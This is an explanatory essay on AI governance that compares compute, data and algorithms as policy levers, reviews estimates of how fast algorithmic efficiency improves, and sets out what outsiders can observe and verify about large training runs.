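# Why algorithmic efficiency gains are harder to monitor and govern than compute

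## The inputs to AI progress and what makes an input governable

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on three technical inputs: computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithms, which are the methods developers use to turn data and computation into a working system. Governments that want to influence AI have concentrated on compute. They restrict the export of advanced chips, require developers to report very large training runs, and pay for national computing centres. Far fewer rules cover algorithms, even though a better algorithm can achieve the same result with fewer chips. The usual explanation is that officials can see, count and withhold chips, whereas a training method is an idea that anyone can use once they learn it.

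### Compute, data and algorithms

The policy scholar Ben Buchanan named the three inputs the "AI triad" in 2020. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) built on his scheme and is the standard statement of the case for governing AI through compute. Nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI wrote it.

Compute comes from chips such as the H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia that developers buy or rent by the thousand. Data includes the text of public web pages. Algorithms include the transformer, a 2017 neural network design that weights the words in a passage by their relevance to one another. Human expertise, or "talent", is also an input, but Sastry and colleagues treat it as secondary because people contribute by producing and combining the other three.

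A training run combines the three inputs. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and the algorithm specifies how those numbers connect and how to change them. The developer splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips then repeat one cycle an enormous number of times. In each cycle, they compute the model's prediction of the next token, compare it with the token that follows in the text, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This first stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Developers then do post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, a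 procedure that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

### FLOP, training compute and inference compute

The unit of this arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the rate chip makers use to quote speed.

For language models, researchers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

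training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the training cycle. As *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains, each parameter uses about two FLOP per token when the model makes its prediction and about four in the backward pass, which works out the corrections. So a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate that a real run achieves 30% of the peak. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the job in a little over three weeks.

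Inference compute is the computing used to run a model after training. Only the prediction step remains, so the compute drops to about two FLOP per parameter per token. For the same imaginary model, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and thirty billion such replies would equal the training run. Popular services generate replies on that scale, which is why most AI computing goes to inference. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload.

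The balance matters for policy because regulators designed the existing compute rules with training in mind, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes. The *International AI Safety Report* found that recent improvements increasingly came from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, where "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

### Scaling laws

Developers spend so heavily on compute because of scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. Researchers call the error "loss", and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of the law as

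L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute (or the number of parameters, or the amount of data), L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling gets below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Since α is small, improvement is expensive. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the gain from doubling the number of parameters at about 5% of the loss, so that halving the loss takes some 10,000 times as many. What developers get for the money is predictability. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, fitted their formula to models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and then forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model, all the way through its training, to within 0.5%.

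A scaling law holds only for a given way of training, though, and a better method shifts the curve. The best-known example comes from DeepMind, which trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters and later one called Chinchilla with only 70 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text, so the two runs used the same compute, and it outperformed Gopher. This was an algorithmic efficiency gain, meaning a change of method that achieves better performance with the same compute, or the same performance with less. Once DeepMind had published the finding, any competitor could train a smaller model on more text without buying more chips.

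Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues caution that ability at a particular task can jump suddenly while loss declines smoothly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so it leaves out whatever a model gains at that stage.

### Four properties of compute

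Sastry and colleagues first argue that compute matters. They note that the amount used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that developers kept paying for more because it kept producing better models. They then argue that four properties make compute governable, meaning that a society could monitor and restrict it.

An input is detectable if an outsider can observe that someone possesses or uses it. Compute seems detectable because large clusters need so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars, and need permits and a negotiated power supply. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. It acknowledges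 exceptions, since an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

An input is excludable if someone can keep it from a chosen actor or take it away. Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Anyone who wants to run a computation must hold the chips or rent time from a company that does, and the holder can cut the power or the network connection. Hackers may steal computing time, but the owner can expel them after discovering the intrusion.

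An input is quantifiable if people can state its amount in agreed units. Chips are easy to count, and each chip model has a published speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues distinguish measuring hardware, which is straightforward, from measuring the training compute behind a particular AI model, for which they say the methods were not yet fully standardised. Reinforcement learning has since made training compute harder to tally. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for instance, includes in its total for the reinforcement learning stage the compute used to generate the model's practice answers, evaluate them with a reference model and update the parameters. A regulator who left out the practice answers would get a smaller number for the same model, so measuring training compute requires agreement on what to count as well as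 on the units.

The last property, a concentrated supply chain, belongs to the industry more than to the chips. A supply chain is concentrated when a handful of producers control a stage that everyone depends on. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. It relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could make, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the design of data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared. New firms cannot easily enter the market, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Concentration strengthens the other properties, because a government that can reach a few firms can track or stop most of the world's supply. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same few gatekeepers could also restrict access to compute for their own benefit.

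### Verifiable and rival

Two further distinctions do a good deal of work in the debate, and writers often blur them.

Detecting something is easier than verifying a claim about it. A claim is verifiable if the person making it can prove it even to someone with good reason to suspect a lie. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model above a certain size. A satellite image can reveal a data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that clusters that serve customers need constant internet traffic, while clusters that train models mostly read data from local storage. Traffic patterns might therefore justify an inspection, but they would hardly settle a dispute between rivals.

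Measuring, reporting, and verifying compute are separate problems, since a company can measure its training compute exactly and report a false figure. The longer paper overlooks this when it defines quantifiability by stating that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar but broader criticism, that the technical feasibility of the main compute policies has been assumed rather than demonstrated.

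A good is excludable if people can be kept from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep anyone from catching them. Television subscriptions are excludable but not rival, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. Compute is both excludable and rival. A chip running one firm's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes the same scarcity within a single company, where compute used for safety research is not available for serving customers or building stronger models.

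An unpublished training method is excludable while its owner keeps it secret, but it is never rival, because ten laboratories can use it at once and each get the full benefit. A government can deprive an owner of chips by confiscating them, but if it obtains a copy of a method, the owner loses only the method's secrecy. Publication also removes most of the excludability, a difficulty that Sastry and colleagues, borrowing the term, call the "copy problem".

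### Tracking, allocating and enforcing

Governments can use these properties in three ways. One is to track compute to learn who is developing advanced AI. Officials can require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts, or require developers to report any model above a compute threshold, the number of FLOP at which legal duties begin. Tracking works only if compute is detectable and quantifiable, and if there is a way to check the reports.

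Governments can also allocate compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and American, British and European authorities have funded public computing facilities for researchers who could not otherwise afford the hardware. Allocation works because compute is excludable and rival, so a chip that goes to a university is not available to a company.

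Governments can also use compute to enforce rules. A regulator might order a cloud provider to cut off a developer who breaks them. Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious schemes, such as chips that can connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, or cryptographic locks that let a risky training run start only if several parties consent. They present these as possibilities for research, and chips with built-in limits on high-speed connections did not exist when they wrote. The three uses overlap in practice, since withholding chips from a rule-breaker both reallocates compute and enforces the rule.

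The paper's authors compared the other inputs with compute on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgments and not measurements.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

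Even if every entry in the table is correct, there is reason to doubt compute-centred governance, because an input can be easy to govern without being the one that matters most. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that this approach persists because it suits the enforcement machinery that export-control officials already had. In small-scale experiments that held training compute fixed, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

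Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance works best when a given level of capability takes a large amount of compute, and algorithmic progress lowers that amount every year. Their case therefore depends on how much compute algorithms need, as well as on the properties of chips. Which of the properties that make compute governable do algorithms and data lack, and does this undermine rules based on compute?

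## How fast algorithms improve, and why the estimates disagree

Sastry and colleagues rated algorithms as moderately quantifiable, and researchers publish figures for how fast algorithms improve, but those figures differ widely. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold. After two years, a developer would need one ninth of the original compute at the lower rate and one 3,600th at the higher. Some of the disagreement is statistical noise, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

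### Measuring a method in units of compute

Researchers measure a training method by the compute it saves. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score with last year's method, and a quarter of that with this year's. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old method needs four times as much training compute to get the same improvement. Tom Davidson and colleagues set out this measure in a 2023 paper on techniques that improve a model after its main training.

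Effective compute applies the idea to all of a developer's methods at once. It is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by how efficient the algorithms are relative to a chosen base year. If algorithms are eight times as efficient as they were in the base year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result.

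Both measures give a single clean number only if a better method saves the same factor of compute at every size of training run. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains this with a graph of capability against training compute on a logarithmic scale. A better method moves the line to the left. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the saving is the same factor at every size. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the run, and any single figure is true at only one point on the graph.

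For this reason Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with

C / f(C)

and f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale. A technique is scale-invariant if f is the same number for every C, and scale-dependent if f changes with C, usually by growing.

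### Where the gains arise

The transformer brought the largest gain from any single change in architecture (the design of the network). It displaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which process a text one token at a time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 for the transformer, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They also cite an earlier comparison on English-to-French translation, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute. A more recent change is the mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues put its gain at about 2, based on other researchers' work.

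Gundlach and colleagues tested several common changes to optimisation, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. They found that a better optimiser improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and that different schedules for the size of each adjustment gave almost no gain.

A developer can also save compute by dividing it differently between model size and training data, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change alone cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time.

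Better data also saves compute, although a cleaner collection of text is hardly an algorithm in the everyday sense. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset, while most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Many estimates of "algorithmic progress" include gains from better data because the researchers had no way to remove them, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress."

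Post-training is the remaining source of efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI's summary, Davidson and colleagues usually found 5- to 30-fold gains from each technique they studied, such as teaching a model to use tools or prompting it to reason in steps. That work predates reasoning models. Epoch AI reports a later estimate that the first of these were worth roughly a tenfold increase in compute on science and mathematics tests. The extra inference compute they need to write longer answers offsets part of that gain.

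### How Ho and colleagues arrived at 8.4 months

The most cited rate comes from Ho and colleagues, and their method shows what such a number contains. They began with the scaling law that DeepMind had fitted for Chinchilla, which separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor on the loss, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

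Ho and colleagues then supposed that algorithmic progress makes each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. They replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Replacing N and D with these gives an augmented scaling law, in which a model's loss depends on its publication date as well as its size and data. Researchers know the loss, size, data and date for each published model, so they can estimate the growth rates a and b by finding the values that fit best. The date term accounts for any improvement that model size and dataset size cannot explain.

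A doubling time follows from the growth rates. Effective parameters have doubled when e^(a(Y − Y₀)) equals 2, which takes ln 2 / a years, and effective data doubles in ln 2 / b years. Training compute is about 6ND, so its effective growth rate is the sum a + b, and the doubling time for effective compute is

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

where T_N and T_D are the doubling times for parameters and data. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

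The data came from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, each tested on one of three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They judged each by leaving one model out, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing model's result. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

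That works out to about 2.7 times a year (2 to the power 12/8.4), with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. People often quote the result as "three times a year". Both figures are well above Moore's law, the trend by which chips double in performance about every two years, or 1.4 times a year.

The choice of formula adds considerable uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best-performing versions, the central estimate hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of between 256 and 1.6 times per year.

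Extrapolating the central rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better pretraining methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scaling contributed more than algorithms did. Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000 figure because no comparison in their dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also say they cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Their estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes any gains developers make afterwards.

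Parker Whitfill raised a more damaging objection, reported in an Epoch AI post. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Some laboratories have better methods and data than others, and they may also have the most compute. The fit can then attribute improvements that came from methods to compute, or the reverse. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The post's author, who worked on the original estimate, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

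### Gains that grow with the size of the run

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the changes responsible. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them by ablation, which means removing one component of a model and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They tested the activation functions, normalisation, position encodings, optimiser and learning-rate schedule of a small modern transformer, all of which researchers had improved over the years. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

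The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for all the changes, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, would predict a combined gain of 21.7 times. When the researchers trained a model with all the changes together, they measured a gain of 7.9 times. Adding generous estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76 times. The figure of 22,000 is still at least 290 times larger.

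Patel and Han's experiments also point to slow progress at small scale. They compared model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, measuring performance by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss. They found that the gains from data and from model recipes were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them. This gives a total gain of about 44 times over six years, or just under 1.9 times a year.

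Gundlach and colleagues propose that the missing gains appear only in large runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how fast loss fell as compute grew. Loss fell faster for the transformer, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gave a gap of about 77 times. But a modern transformer and one without the post-2017 improvements had nearly parallel curves, so the advantage from those improvements barely changed with scale.

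They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters against data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the scale-invariant changes together | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are fractions of the logarithm of the total, since the gains multiply. The total is equivalent to a gain of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023, and is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this gap could come from data selection, small innovations they did not test, or error in the curves.

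That error could be large. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on a trend holding across five more orders of magnitude. A small change in the LSTM's slope would change that figure considerably. Gundlach and colleagues concede that researchers have spent years tuning transformers and far less time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, their evidence that some gains depend on scale is stronger than their evidence for any exact multiplier, because the gap had already widened within the range they tested.

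Scale dependence makes it hard to define a single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, using more compute each time but never changing the method. Compared with an LSTM, these models become about 63% more efficient each year, because transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute increases. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the yearly rate of progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues derive both results from the same models. The 63% gain is real in that an LSTM would need that much more compute each year to keep up, but it comes from larger training runs rather than new algorithms.

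The size of this distortion depends on how old the researcher's baseline is. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better methods. Its old scaling curve implies that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3. Some of that gain exists only because the second run was larger. To remove that part, the company should train a model with the new methods on the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain from the methods alone is 2.5.

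Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress over short intervals like this one. If so, scale dependence inflates their figures only a little. It inflates comparisons going back to 2012 far more, when the largest training runs were tiny by later standards.

### From 3 times a year to 60

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that level.

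The slopes differed by level, with a median of 16 times a year. When Scher averaged them using weights based on his own judgement of each level, he got about 60. Both figures come from the same dataset and differ only in how the slopes are combined. His forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Trend lines of this kind often rest on a handful of models, and one odd pair can produce an absurd slope. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to about 240 million times a year (5¹²), but the comparison shows only that the two companies trained their models differently. Scher's result does not depend on Grok alone, though. The discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually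 be 60× per Year* includes slopes of 16 to 26 times a year at three score levels that exclude such models.

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods that lets leading developers build more capable models than any before. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI notes that distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model but does not help anyone surpass the strongest one. Catch-up progress could therefore be several times faster than frontier progress without the two figures contradicting each other.

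Several other choices push recent estimates up. Scher's models include the gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues excluded. Scher also measures capability with benchmarks, which developers increasingly train for, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Researchers normally count only the compute that went into the final model. If a developer used a large model to generate training text for a small one, the small model seems to have required less compute than it did.

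| Source | What it covers | How the figure was reached | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Augmented scaling law | 2.7 |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025, with post-training | Lines through the most efficient models | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) |
| Epoch AI | All training, with post-training | Judgement from the literature | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) |

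Estimates vary with the method, even when the same researchers study the same subject. A 2025 study by Ho and others, listed by Epoch AI, estimated the rate in three ways and got 6, 10 and 20 times a year. Some separate evidence supports the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It also quotes an estimate of about 3 times a year, which researchers derived from the falling price of using open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train but scored far better on a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies 2 to 5 times a year.

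Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold gain per year, is higher than any of these because it includes post-training. The post's author is not confident in it and finds one implication hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, although the two models have broadly similar designs. Better data and scale dependence might explain much of the difference, but the author is not convinced that they explain enough of it.

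The compute needed to match an existing language model seems to have been falling at least twofold a year, and probably several-fold since 2023. The evidence does not support a more exact figure, and quoting 3 or 60 without saying what the number measures goes further than the researchers did.

### What the loss data of 2026 can show

Most of these estimates rely on public models and on outsiders' guesses about their compute. OpenAI released better data in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, and the logarithm of perplexity is the loss.

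*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) tracks loss across 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The study, done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

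The figure of 7.1 is the ratio of two slopes on a plot of loss against release date, so it cannot be compared with the yearly rates in the table above. It does not show that algorithms began to improve seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model for longer, and the plot does not show how much compute each model used. To convert a fall in loss into a compute-equivalent gain, a researcher needs the training compute of both models and the scaling curve of the older method.

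gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no sudden burst of invention. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute took effect together. The post presents this as the explanation to beat, and does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, the slow decline before 2026 understates how fast OpenAI's methods were improving, and the steep decline afterwards overstates it.

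The measurement has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model's loss per token can rise even if it predicts the text equally well. OpenAI has also said that it used little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems caused the bend in the curve, but allows that they could have.

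Loss doesn't capture any of the gains from post-training, as Kaplan stressed. By Mowshowitz's reading, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, so anyone tracking OpenAI by loss alone would have concluded that it was barely making progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their loss was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

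In late November, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 with downloadable weights, and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from that loss and the model's release date. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. About 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something loss does not measure. This share may differ for the leading companies' private models, whose post-training budgets could be quite different.

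Even with these gaps, loss can show that pretraining has improved when a count of FLOP cannot. If a company finds a better pretraining method and uses the same compute as before, its loss falls but its FLOP total does not change. This comparison requires the test text to stay the same, and an outsider cannot determine from it how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

### Why an efficiency gain has no fixed unit

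A FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic in every laboratory and every year, so two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP add up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Efficiency gains do not combine so simply. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements produced a 7.9-fold gain together, although their separate gains multiplied to 21.7. A regulator therefore could not work out a developer's total efficiency from a list of its techniques.

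The measured gain also depends on the performance target. In image recognition, a 2020 study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the choice of AlexNet matters. Older methods could have reached an easier target with a little more compute, so the new methods would seem to contribute less. If the target were harder, the older methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and nearly all the credit would go to the new ones.

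Gundlach and colleagues point out that a measure based on FLOP doesn't fully count some useful improvements. It misses FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out the transformer's central calculation, which saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. It also undercounts changes that keep large training runs from breaking down.

If a company told a regulator that its new method was three times as efficient, the regulator would need to know on which test, at what training compute, and compared with which earlier method. The company could truthfully report whichever combination gave the most convenient figure, and only the company would have the scaling curves needed to check that figure. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the results of training with their new methods at the previous year's compute, which would at least let outsiders compare new and old methods at the same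 compute.

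## What an outsider can see of a training run and of a new technique

Outsiders can rarely check what a company claims about the efficiency of its methods. They can more easily check its claims about compute, because a large training run leaves physical traces.

### The footprint of a large run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of their peak speed. The work takes

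10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

Someone has to buy those chips, and only a few firms sell them. The chips also need a building and a great deal of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could verify agreements on AI, equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate the cluster draws about 29 megawatts, or 700,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which is almost 200 times the daily consumption that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Nearly all of this energy becomes heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings in satellite images. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud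 company will bill for about 69 million chip-hours and will also have records of the chip type, network layout and power use.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The run in the example uses almost three times that much power.

Accounting for every chip is harder than finding one large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's inventory of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large facilities, so a broader search would find more. Of the chips it could not trace to a particular company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. The 29,000 chips in the example are less than 1% of those 3.4 million.

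### Estimating and checking training compute

An outsider who knows a model's parameters and training tokens can estimate its training compute with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Leading developers now seldom publish either number. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

For 29,000 H100s over 100 days, the number of chips, their peak speed and the running time multiply to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run used 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips achieved 30% of their peak, and 1.25 × 10²⁶ if they achieved 50%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates, but not this percentage, could not tell whether the run passed 10²⁶. The estimate is less accurate if the developer used some of the cluster for other work, and for some recent models outsiders have only been able to guess from the company's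 total supply of chips.

Regulators can see little more than other outsiders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Export controls have a similar weakness. They work only if officials know where a chip goes after its sale, but by themselves they provide no way to detect smuggling or resale through a third country.

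Engineers have proposed many tools to fill these gaps. The same paper rates 20 of them by readiness, and they vary a great deal:

| Tool | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Usable now | Each covers one provider and misses chips that developers own |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for coarse detection | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
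| Software that classifies workloads | Usable now where operators cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to mislead it |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate with one another |
| Meters on the chip that count FLOP | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Some of the usable tools perform well under favorable conditions. Classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. No published study has measured how often power monitoring alone would misclassify other work as training.

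A treaty between rivals would need more than this, and the paper concludes that the tools most useful for treaties, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they exist for debugging and do not resist tampering. One proposal would add thousands of small security blocks to each chip. These would use less than 1% of its transistors, so the obstacle is time rather than space. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to contain them.

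### A technique that halves the compute

Suppose researchers at the same company find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. The change may be a few lines of code or, as with Chinchilla, a different balance between model size and the amount of training text. Researchers test such ideas in small runs on the chips they use for everything else, so the discovery requires no unusual purchases, new buildings or distinctive power use.

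The company can then train its planned model on 14,500 chips in 100 days, or on all 29,000 in 50 days. An observer who sees the smaller footprint cannot tell that the model is as good as the one the company first planned, and may conclude that the company has become less ambitious. The company can instead use the full 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method, which leaves the footprint unchanged.

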